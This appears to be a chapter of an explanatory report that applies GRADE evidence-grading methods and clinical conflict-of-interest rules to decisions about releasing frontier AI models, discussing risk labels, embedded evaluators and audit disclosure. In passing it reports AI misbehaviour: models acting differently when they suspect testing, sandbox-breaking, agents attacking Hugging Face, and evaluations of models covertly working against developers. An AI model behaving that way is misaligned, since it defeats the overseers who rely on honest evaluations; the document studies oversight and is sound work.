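Hazards that nobody listed are harder to deal with. GRADE includes empty rows for outcomes that no study measured, but these help only if the panel thought of the outcome. The cyber template relies on monitoring to catch new kinds of attack after release. Barrett and colleagues point out that someone then has to assess the risk that monitoring will miss an attack nobody has imagined.

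A developer could estimate how complete its list of hazards is with a method that ecologists use to count animals. Two teams list hazards separately. If one finds 20, the other finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 12 = 25. The teams have found 23 different hazards between them, so about two are missing. The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. Teams that have read the same papers will tend to overlook the same hazards, so the true total is probably higher.

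## Separating the strength of a recommendation from the certainty of evidence

Rating the whole argument does not settle whether to release the model. A developer may be almost certain that a model adds a small risk and still not know whether its benefits justify that risk, while another may have only weak evidence of danger and be right to hold its model back. GRADE panels face both problems, so they grade the strength of their recommendations separately from the certainty of the evidence.

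### From evidence to advice

According to *Core GRADE 7*, panels that use Core GRADE start by looking for evidence on patients' preferences and setting the minimal important difference for each outcome. They then weigh three primary considerations: the certainty of evidence, patients' values, and the balance of benefits, harms and burdens. A panel that advises a whole population also considers cost, feasibility, acceptability and equity. Finally, the panel states the values behind its recommendation, so that people with different values can see why they might decide differently.

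The strength of a recommendation depends partly on how clearly the benefits outweigh the harms. Low-dose aspirin prevents deaths and repeat heart attacks with few side effects and at little cost, so Schünemann and colleagues consider a strong recommendation very likely. After a kidney transplant, the drug tacrolimus keeps more of the new kidneys working than cyclosporine but causes more diabetes. A panel would probably make a conditional recommendation, because patients could reasonably choose either drug.

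A close decision can be hard even when the evidence is highly certain. In *Defining certainty of net benefit*, Alper, Oettgen and colleagues mention cancer treatments that are certain both to prolong life and to cause serious toxicity. More trials would not help a patient decide whether the extra months are worth the side effects. Occasionally a panel makes no recommendation. Adults with thalassaemia major, an inherited blood disorder, can have a transplant that may cure them but carries a 33% risk of early death, or continue with transfusions and an uncertain future. Schünemann and colleagues accept that a panel might only advise these patients to discuss the choice with their doctor.

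In medicine, a conditional recommendation leaves the choice to the patient. This does not work for AI models, because people who might be attacked with a model's help cannot decline its release. GRADE's advice to policy makers is easier to apply to AI. Policy makers can adopt a strong recommendation as policy in most situations, but a conditional one requires substantial debate among the people affected, and regions may settle on different policies. For an AI developer, a conditional recommendation would mean releasing the model only under stated conditions, after consulting people outside the company.

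The secondary considerations also have counterparts in deployment decisions. Cost includes the delay and the price of the safeguards. Feasibility includes whether the company could withdraw the model in practice. Acceptability depends on whether the public would tolerate the risk. Equity depends on who gets access, since a vetting programme may suit a large laboratory better than a small one.

### When low certainty supports a strong recommendation

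Schünemann and colleagues discourage strong recommendations based on low or very low certainty evidence but allow five exceptions. In each, the panel would have "a low level of regret" if later evidence proved the panel wrong. The medical examples below come from Schünemann and colleagues and from MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*. The release decisions are one way to apply those examples to AI.

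| Situation | Medical recommendation | Equivalent release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Life-threatening emergency, uncertain benefit | Give vitamin K to a patient on warfarin who is bleeding inside the skull | During a wave of cyberattacks on hospitals, give their security staff a model that may find the flaws first |
| Uncertain benefit, certain harm | Do not treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, with azathioprine and prednisone | Keep a filter that demonstrably stops attacks, even if the model might be more useful without it |
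| Benefits probably similar, one option certainly less harmful | Treat an early stomach lymphoma by clearing the bacterium *H. pylori* instead of with radiotherapy | If two versions seem about equally useful, release the one that did better in reliable safety tests |
| Benefits certainly similar, one option possibly more harmful | Avoid certain newer blood thinners in pregnancy | If two versions are equally useful, reject the one that behaved recklessly in a few audits |
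| Possible catastrophic harm | Do not give testosterone to men with prostate cancer | Withhold a model if weak evidence suggests that it could help someone cause mass deaths |

Developers could easily abuse the first exception. The patient with the bleed is already in danger, has no better option, and personally bears the risk of the treatment. A developer that expects its model to speed up medical research cannot say the same of the people someone might kill by misusing the model.

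The third and fourth exceptions would probably be the most useful in practice, because developers often choose between versions of a model or sets of safeguards. They apply only if the benefits are about equal. When Anthropic chose between two versions of Mythos 5, staff found the riskier one more usable, so neither exception would have applied, and somebody would have had to judge how much usability was worth a small and uncertain difference in alignment scores.

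### Potential catastrophic harm

The fifth exception has two versions. Schünemann and colleagues describe high-certainty evidence of modest benefits alongside low-certainty evidence of a possible catastrophe. A developer could reply that this version does not apply because its model's benefits are large. The version that MAGICapp reproduces covers benefits of varying size, whatever their certainty, so the developer would have to argue that the benefits are large enough to justify the risk.

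A simple calculation shows why catastrophic harm justifies different standards for releasing and withholding. Let *p* be the probability that a model is unsafe. Releasing a safe model brings a benefit B, releasing an unsafe one does harm C, and withholding the model brings neither. Releasing is better on average only if

(1 − p) × B > p × C

which is the same as

p < B / (B + C)

If the harm would be as large as the benefit, the developer should release the model whenever it is more likely safe than not. If the harm would be 999 times as large, the developer should release it only when more than 99.9% sure that it is safe. Someone who wants to stop the release then only has to show that the probability of danger is above 0.1%, and weak evidence may be enough for that. This asymmetry comes entirely from the stakes, and it would reverse if delay were the greater danger.

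C should include only the harm that this release adds. A developer may argue that withholding its model would prevent little harm because a rival will release an equally dangerous one anyway. Sometimes that will be true, but if every developer made this argument about the others, none would withhold its model.

The exception still requires some evidence, because otherwise a panel could forbid anything by imagining a catastrophe. For example, in men with prostate cancer, low-certainty evidence suggests that testosterone makes the cancer spread. For an AI model, suitable evidence might be a near miss, an uplift trial with a worrying but imprecise result, or a test in which the model completed a dangerous task. The exception would not apply to a developer with no evidence either way, but the developer still could not justify release with a safety case, because it bears the burden of proof.

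### How guideline panels use the exceptions

Guideline panels often make strong recommendations on weak evidence, even though such recommendations are supposed to be exceptions. In *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, Chong, Sharp and colleagues (2023) examined eight Irish national guidelines. Of 151 strong recommendations, 96 (64%) were discordant, meaning they rested on low or very low certainty evidence or, in 18 cases, on no studies.

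Chong and colleagues then checked whether the 78 discordant recommendations that had some evidence fitted any of the five situations. They report in one place that 55 did and in another that 57 did. The breakdown adds up to 57: 36 for life-threatening situations, 14 for uncertain benefit and certain harm, six for probably similar benefits, one for certainly similar benefits, and none for potential catastrophic harm. Most of the rest concerned local procedure, such as which organisation should be responsible for a task. The researchers inferred which situation applied, because none of the guidelines named the exception it was using.

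Half of the guidelines dealt with emergencies, which helps to explain the high rate. Chong and colleagues cite rates of 12% for UpToDate, an electronic medical textbook, 47% for the Infectious Diseases Society of America and over 50% for the World Health Organization. They also mention reasons unrelated to evidence. Some panel members think doctors will ignore conditional advice, some want to meet the needs of health ministries, and some are sure a treatment works even though they rated the evidence as low certainty. A company's release committee would probably feel similar pressures, since a conditional release is harder to explain to customers and may earn less.

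A high rate of discordant recommendations does not necessarily indicate carelessness. Gao, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive consideration of multiple determinants from evidence to recommendations in guidelines*, compared guidelines for traditional Chinese medicine with guidelines from GRADE's own developers. By their counts, the two groups had nearly the same share of strong recommendations on low or very low certainty evidence, but the reviewers judged them very differently.

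| | Traditional Chinese medicine | GRADE's developers |
|---|---|---|
| Strong recommendations | 926 | 184 |
| Discordant | 504 (54%) | 104 (57%) |
| Discordant but fitting one of the five situations | 19 (4%) | 91 (88%) |

The comparison has weaknesses. Many of the Chinese guidelines did not use GRADE, so Gao and colleagues had to convert other scales. They also did not check whether the original certainty ratings were right. GRADE's developers wrote the five exceptions, so they had an advantage in applying them.

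In the same data, GRADE's developers advised against an intervention in 191 of 864 recommendations, whereas the Chinese guidelines did so in at most two of 2,094. This difference is easier to interpret than the previous one. Approval from a process that almost never rejects anything is hard to trust. Anyone reviewing a developer's safety cases should therefore ask how many proposed releases the company has delayed, restricted or abandoned because of them. A developer that releases a model on low-certainty evidence should also have to name the exception it relies on, so that reviewers do not have to guess.

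### Certainty of net benefit

The overall certainty rating in GRADE can mislead readers because it does not cover how benefits compare with harms. A cancer drug may have a high rating even when it is unclear whether patients are better off with it. Alper and colleagues propose that panels directly rate their certainty of net benefit.

The panel chooses the outcomes, gives each a weight for its importance, and adds the weighted benefits and harms. If the effects are independent and normally distributed, it can also calculate a confidence interval for the total. Suppose that a drug prevents 20 strokes per 1,000 patients (95% confidence interval 10 to 30) and causes 15 serious bleeds (9 to 21). If patients consider a stroke twice as bad as a bleed, the net benefit, measured in bleeds avoided, is

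(2 × 20) − 15 = 25

The half-widths of the two weighted intervals are 20 and 6, so the half-width for the total is √(20² + 6²), or about 21. The interval runs from 4 to 46, entirely on the side of benefit. If patients consider strokes and bleeds equally bad, the same trials give a net benefit of only 5, with an interval from −7 to 17, so the drug may do more harm than good.

The panel rates the precision of the net effect and the certainty of the least certain outcome that could change the answer, then uses the lower rating. It repeats the calculation with other reasonable weights and lowers its rating if the net benefit disappears for some of them. Alper and colleagues suggest that panels might strongly recommend an action only when they have high certainty of net benefit, but strongly recommend against one when they have moderate or high certainty of net harm. They had not tested the proposal,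 and it is not official GRADE guidance.

For AI releases, the proposal would count benefits as well as risks, whereas safety cases usually cover only risks. However, the arithmetic is much less reliable. Suppose a model would save about 200 lives over two years through better medical care, and its release adds an estimated 2 in 100,000 to the probability of an attack that kills a million people. The expected harm is 20 deaths, which leaves a net benefit of 180 lives. If the added probability could be as high as 3 in 10,000, the expected harm could be 300 deaths, and the release might cause more deaths than it prevents. With the original estimate of 2 in 100,000, an attack that killed ten million people would reduce the expected net benefit to zero.

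The formula for the interval doesn't apply here either, because it requires a normal distribution and the harm is nearly always zero and very rarely enormous. Taken literally, the suggested thresholds would also weaken the exception for catastrophic harm, since low certainty of net harm would no longer support strong advice against release. A developer can avoid this by releasing the model only when the certainty of net benefit is high.

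### One label for risk and certainty

In November 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. It also warned that the model's real-world behaviour is harder to predict because the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did (Help Net Security, "Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior", November 2026). The warning concerns how certain the risk rating is, so a reader who sees only the word "low" cannot tell whether the evidence behind it is good.

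A GRADE-style statement would rate the estimated risk and the certainty of the evidence separately. If reviewers rated the behavioural tests down two levels for evaluation awareness, the statement would read "estimated risk low, certainty of evidence low", with the reason for the downgrade beside it.

Anthropic has also let one label carry both kinds of information. In September 2026, when it released Mythos 5.1, Anthropic moved its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" and attributed the change to "increased uncertainty" after the cybersecurity incidents. There is a good argument for doing this. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a model's risk is 1 in 10,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100. The overall probability of harm is

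(0.9 × 0.0001) + (0.1 × 0.01) = 0.00109

or about 11 in 10,000. Uncertainty has made the risk about eleven times as large as the most likely figure, and a developer who must decide today should use the larger number.

But the combined number does not show whether more testing would help. Another model might have the same overall risk of 11 in 10,000, but so well established that more testing would not change the estimate. For the uncertain model, a good enough test would show nine times out of ten that the risk was only 1 in 10,000, and the other time it would prevent a dangerous release. The developer therefore has a strong reason to run more tests before release only for the uncertain model.

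Other documents separate the two judgements more clearly. METR (2026) described itself as "uncertain" but thought it "unlikely" that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) states many of its claims as likelihoods and has a separate section on limitations, including the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. It describes unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment as "very unlikely". None of the four claims supporting this conclusion is stated more strongly than "unlikely", and two are stated only as "somewhat unlikely". Together they justify the stronger conclusion only if they do not share a flaw, and evaluation awareness might affect more than one of them.

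The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses separate scales for confidence and likelihood. Under its 2010 guidance, authors express confidence on five levels from very low to very high, based on the evidence and how far experts agree. They express likelihood in words with fixed numerical ranges, such as "very unlikely" for 0 to 10%. The guidance warns against treating confidence as a probability, so authors can call an outcome unlikely with only medium confidence in that judgment.

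AI developers could copy this arrangement, but they would need different numbers. The lowest step on the climate scale, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0 to 1%. A limit of 1 in 10,000 is a hundred times smaller than the top of that range, so a scale for catastrophic risk would need several more steps below 1%. Even neighbouring labels can cause mistakes. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected "low" to "very low" in the summary of the Mythos 5 system card because the summary did not match the main text.

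### R-BED

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, would make the separation compulsory. R-BED, or Risk-Based Evaluability Design, applies to a whole system, meaning a model together with its tools, permissions, safeguards and setting. Assessors keep three records:

- The test result contains counts, confidence intervals and logs.
- The evidence assessment gives each claim one of four statuses: supported within stated limits, refuted, unresolved or not applicable.
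- The deployment decision is to deploy, restrict, escalate to a higher authority, remediate or stop.

Assessors first set the highest failure rate they will tolerate. A claim is supported only if the upper confidence bound on the failure rate is at or below that limit, so passing a test is not always enough. For example, 299 trials with no failures support the claim that the failure rate is at most 1%, but leave open whether it is at most 0.1%.

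Eight rules govern the decision. One forbids deployment while any claim connected with a severe or irreversible harm is unresolved. This goes further than GRADE's exception for catastrophic harm, since a lack of evidence is enough to block the release. Another rule applies to restricted releases when a claim about such a harm is refuted or unresolved. It requires the developer to name a control outside the model that prevents the harm from reaching people, and to give evidence that the control works. Limiting the release to a small percentage of users does not satisfy this rule. That is sensible for biological misuse, because one capable attacker among the first thousand users would be enough to cause the harm.

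Srivastava, an independent researcher, does not claim that R-BED improves decisions, and nobody has validated it. Most of its parts are standard practice elsewhere. It checks the record, not the system, so a developer with poor tests could satisfy every rule and still release something unsafe. R-BED uses "unresolved" both for a claim that narrowly missed its threshold and for one with almost no evidence, which GRADE's levels would distinguish. GRADE would also add a weighing of benefits against harms, which none of R-BED's eight rules requires.

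### Matching the release to the evidence

The table combines these ideas for a model that could contribute to a catastrophe. It assumes that the best estimate of the risk is below the limit and that the expected benefits outweigh the expected harms. If the best estimate is above the limit, the developer should withhold the model regardless of how certain the evidence is.

| Certainty that the risk is below the limit | Model that the company hosts | Weights that anyone can download |
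|---|---|---|
| High | Release | Release |
| Moderate | Staged release that the company can reverse | Withhold |
| Low | Vetted users only, with a tested control against the specific harm | Withhold |
| Very low | Research access only | Withhold |

The two middle entries for hosted models are the conditional options. Because the harm would be so large, the table is stricter than Core GRADE, which generally allows strong recommendations on moderate-certainty evidence. For lesser harms, a developer could reasonably move up a row. Downloadable weights have no conditional option because nobody can recall them.

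The option of allowing access only for research also comes from GRADE. Schünemann and colleagues let panels recommend that a treatment be used only in research if the evidence is insufficient for a decision, further studies could greatly reduce the uncertainty, and those studies are worth their cost. The panel should also specify which questions to study. For an AI model, the research might be an uplift trial or testing by outside evaluators.

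Staged release, like accelerated drug approval, depends on being able to reverse the decision in time. A company can withdraw a model within hours, but users keep what they have already learned from it. Staged release is therefore good for limiting harms that build up gradually and leave traces, such as fraud or break-ins by AI agents, but much less useful against a single attack prepared in secret.

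The conditions attached to a release must also address the risk about which the evidence is uncertain. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that use the same underlying model but have different release conditions. Fable has strong safeguards against cyber and biological misuse and is available to everyone, while organisations working in security or biomedical research must apply for access to Mythos. These restrictions address what users might do with the model, but the low certainty described above concerns what the model might do by itself. Vetting a hospital's security team, for example, does not make an agent's behaviour more predictable. The relevant conditions for that risk would be limits on what agents can do without approval and monitoring that can stop them.

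### Who needs strong evidence?

People who argue about AI regulation disagree over the same asymmetry. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to restrictions based on forecasts of human extinction. They argue that these forecasts are little more than guesses, because forecasters have no comparable past events to count and no established theory to calculate from. They also argue that a government should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

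Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reply to such demands in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They value evidence, but argue that too high a standard of evidence leads regulators to systematically neglect some risks. They point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They argue that the first aim of AI policy should be to help people identify and study the risks, and list 15 regulatory goals that would do so.

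GRADE's exceptions can support either side, depending on what counts as the intervention. If the intervention is a new law, its costs are fairly certain and its benefits uncertain, so the second exception supports a strong recommendation against it. If the intervention is releasing the model, the possible harm is catastrophic, so the fifth exception supports a strong recommendation against releasing it. Only the default differs between the two cases. A safety case settles the default by placing the burden of proof on the developer, but Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly object that a government needs a better reason than a company does to make that choice for everyone.

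The test of low regret is more helpful because it applies to both kinds of mistake. Requiring companies to report incidents or give evaluators access is a small burden, and a legislature can repeal the requirement, so weak evidence of danger is enough to justify it. Delaying one model for a few months is a larger burden, but it preserves most of the benefits and allows time to gather the missing evidence. An indefinite ban on a whole class of models would bring large and certain losses, so its supporters should have to show more than that a catastrophe is conceivable. It is reasonable to demand strong evidence for a broad restriction that is hard to reverse, but not for asking a developer to wait for the results of a trial.

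## Conflicts of interest among those who rate and decide

Grading evidence for a release takes judgement at almost every step. Someone has to decide whether evaluation awareness should lower a rating by one level or two, and whether a laboratory task is close enough to a real attack. If that person gains from the release, every close call can be decided in favour of release without anyone breaking a rule. Medical guideline panels are familiar with this problem, because the specialists who understand a drug best have often taken money from the company that sells it.

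### The clinical safeguards

The US Institute of Medicine, now the National Academy of Medicine, set the best-known standards in *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011). The World Health Organization's *Handbook for Guideline Development* (2014) and nine principles that the Guidelines International Network (GIN) published in 2015 cover much the same ground. Put together, they give roughly this procedure:

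1. Candidates declare their interests in writing before anyone appoints them. The Institute of Medicine includes planned work and income from performing the procedure under review. GIN has members update their declarations at every meeting.
2. An oversight committee sets the rules on conflicts and applies them, so members do not judge their own cases. The WHO also publishes the names and short biographies of proposed members and invites comments.
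3. Members sell investments that the recommendations could affect and leave company advisory boards.
4. The chair has no conflicts. If that is impossible, GIN wants an unconflicted co-chair to lead the panel.
5. Members with conflicts make up a minority of the panel.
6. Nobody with a direct financial conflict helps decide the direction or strength of a recommendation.
7. A separate team reviews the evidence. At the WHO, this team presents its findings to the panel but does not make the recommendations.
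8. Funders have no part in developing the guideline.

Separating the two teams matters because, under GRADE, a panel member who already wants to recommend a drug could support that recommendation by rating the evidence generously. If others have already rated the evidence, that member has to argue openly that the benefits outweigh the harms, or explain why the ratings are wrong.

### Intellectual conflicts

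People can also be attached to a conclusion for reasons other than money. Guyatt, Akl and colleagues (2010), in *The Vexing Problem of Guidelines and Conflict of Interest*, define an intellectual conflict as academic activity that could attach someone to a particular point of view. The clearest case is a researcher who ran one of the trials that a guideline panel must rate. For a set of guidelines on blood thinners, Guyatt and colleagues proposed giving intellectual conflicts the same weight as financial ones and putting a methodologist without conflicts in charge of each chapter.

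Bero and Grundy (2016) argue in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* that a researcher can give up a consultancy but not a belief or a career. They worry that treating every conviction as a conflict draws attention away from financial conflicts and gives panels an excuse to exclude people with inconvenient views. They would rather deal with nonfinancial interests by choosing a varied panel.

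Both positions have some merit in AI safety, a small field where many people have publicly said how dangerous they think the models are. Excluding all of them would leave few people who understand the evaluations. But the narrower rule, that nobody should rate their own study, is easy to apply. SecureBio builds virology benchmarks, argues that capability tests deserve more weight, and now works as an evaluator for Anthropic. It should explain its tests to a panel and let someone else rate them.

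### Whether conflicts change recommendations

The best summary of the clinical evidence is a Cochrane methodology review by Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020). It pools studies of whether documents by people with financial ties to a company were more likely to favour that company's drug or device.

| Type of document | Relative risk of a favourable recommendation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
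| Clinical guidelines | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four combined | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

A relative risk of 1.26 would mean that if 50 of every 100 documents without such ties favoured a product, 63 of every 100 documents with them would. None of the four types of document gives a clear result by itself. Nejstgaard and colleagues found one usable study of intellectual and professional interests, which covered 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening. Guidelines with a radiologist among the authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine screening, but the confidence interval for that ratio ran from 0.92 to 4.77.

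These comparisons are observational, and Nejstgaard and colleagues stress the risk of confounding. For example, a company may hire experts who already liked its drug. Under GRADE, this evidence would start at low certainty, so the clinical rules on conflicts are themselves strong recommendations based on low-certainty evidence. Probably the best defence of these rules is that little would be lost if they proved unnecessary.

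A second Cochrane review, by Lundh and colleagues (2017), covers a situation closer to that of an AI developer testing its own model. Manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and devices reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51). The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual checks for risk of bias, and they more often reported adequate blinding. A rater who looks only for methodological flaws could therefore miss the cause of the difference, such as a weak comparator or a generous reading of the results.

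Guideline bodies fell far short of the Institute of Medicine's standards when it issued them. Neuman, Korenstein and colleagues (2011) examined 14 American and Canadian guidelines on diabetes and high cholesterol and found that 150 of the 288 panel members (52%) had financial conflicts. The share was 16% for government-sponsored guidelines and 69% for the rest. Of the 73 members who had formally declared no conflicts, eight had some. Kung, Miller and Mackowiak (2012) scored 114 guidelines against 18 of the standards, and the median guideline met eight. Fewer than half included any information about conflicts, and in those that did, 71% of the chairs had a conflict.

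### One company in every role

A drug company runs trials of its own product and writes the application for approval, but it does not approve the drug or write the guideline. An AI developer, by contrast, usually builds the model, runs most of the evaluations, writes the safety case and decides whether to release the model. Many of its employees own shares in it, and the Institute of Medicine's rule on investments would keep almost all of those employees off a guideline panel.

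Until late 2026, outsiders mostly tested finished or nearly finished models, briefly and on the developer's terms. OpenAI has described such work as a supplement to the evaluations it runs under its own safety framework. In September 2026, after the public learned that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with "employee-like" access.

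### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic was the first to give outside evaluators employee-like access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on October 15 that METR staff had begun working under this arrangement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic supplies the six with equipment and workspace. METR publishes its own results. Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company has no veto.

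The lack of a veto is new. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed part of Anthropic's August report under older terms that let Anthropic block publication or redact anything. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But even a rarely used veto leads to selective reporting, because readers see only the reviews that the company let through.

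METR accepts no payment from Anthropic or other AI companies, and no donations from employees of frontier developers. It is funded by other donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, but it does accept large amounts of free model use. METR also has considerable influence over the questions to be assessed. Its published proposal, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, covers alignment, control and the speed-up of AI research, and its November assessment of Anthropic addressed the last of these.

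Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture's AI business will test models and safeguards and conduct alignment assessments. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays for this work and thinks that pooled or government funding would be better.

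Under Anthropic's own criteria, independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A firm as large as Accenture might not depend on any single client. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, so a finding that frontier models are unsafe to deploy would hurt that work. Under GIN's principles, Accenture could present evidence to a panel but not vote.

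METR has ties of another kind. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No" and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. That standard is fair, and a panel could apply it to individual staff members without disqualifying METR as a whole.

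Gyges' other complaint, that METR has no authority Anthropic cannot revoke, is harder to answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors work for a public authority, and a bank cannot dismiss them. Anthropic invited METR and still makes the release decisions. It acknowledges this, writing that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility".

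### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organisations, each with a defined subject, and sets out protocols for conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication.

| Assessor | Subject | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
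| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the staff |
| Goodfire | Training runs, studied through the model's internal workings | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publishes some findings |

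The scopes are narrow, but the questions are good. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers training, evaluations, internal use and whether an untrustworthy model's reasoning would expose it, which are the points where an argument that a model is trustworthy could fail. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's role looks more like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, but a possible sale of that size is the kind of interest a disclosure form should capture.

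Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the terms. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI decides on requests for further access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes. That committee is the closest equivalent to GIN's oversight committee in either company's arrangements, but it belongs to the organisation being assessed.

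Under an unusual rule in its terms, Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a finding, but not merely because the finding is unfavourable.

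In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics say this falls well short of the September promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

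The restriction on conversations seems more damaging than the narrow scopes. Assessors get only the documents they know to ask for, but an employee can tell them about a recently dropped test that they wouldn't have known to ask about.

### When readers cannot see the evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to say that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

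METR's outside view differed from Anthropic's public account of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In August, Anthropic's public report said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

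None of this shows that Anthropic's interests distorted its judgement. The private report was candid, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were quite unsure how to interpret the evidence. But a conflict of interest can most easily sway a rating when the number falls just below a threshold. The public learned of the disagreement only because somebody without a stake in the company had read the private version.

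Readers of the redacted report have only a conclusion, a list of what is missing and METR's reputation to go on. Drug assessment in England offers a workable solution. A company that wants the health service to pay for a drug submits its evidence to the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). An independent academic group critiques the submission, and a committee then makes the recommendation. Both the group and the committee see confidential data that NICE removes from the public documents. AI assessments could follow the same rule. If a developer wants credit for secret evidence, everyone who rates the evidence or votes on the decision should be able to read it.

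### Disclosure and its limits

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a common format for disclosure, in which every report on an AI evaluation states six things: who the auditors were, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The fifth, called integrity, bears most directly on conflicts of interest.

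Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on each item, from 0 for no information to 2 for a full account. Integrity, which covers how auditors were selected, their conflicts of interest and their contracts, had the lowest average score, at 0.15. Only three reports had any information on it, mostly about the contracts of people hired to provide a human baseline. Twelve reports described the auditors' expertise, but only three gave their background. Only 8 of 21 governance frameworks called for disclosure about integrity. These included the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but not those of OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI.

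The scores measure how much the reports disclosed, not how well the auditors worked. They also predate the embedded assessments, whose terms are much more open. METR (2025) contributed to AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluators, and Transluce plans to document its working conditions under that standard.

Disclosure does not remove a conflict, however, and can make its effects worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers allowed for the bias, but not enough, and their guesses were less accurate than without disclosure.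 Somebody should therefore act on what an audit card contains, as happens with the declaration form in medicine.

### Who should pay and choose the auditors

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI", July 2026). How much the audits reveal will depend heavily on who selects the auditors and who pays them.

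Pollution auditing provides unusually good evidence on conflicts of interest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised experiment on this system. Under the old rules, auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

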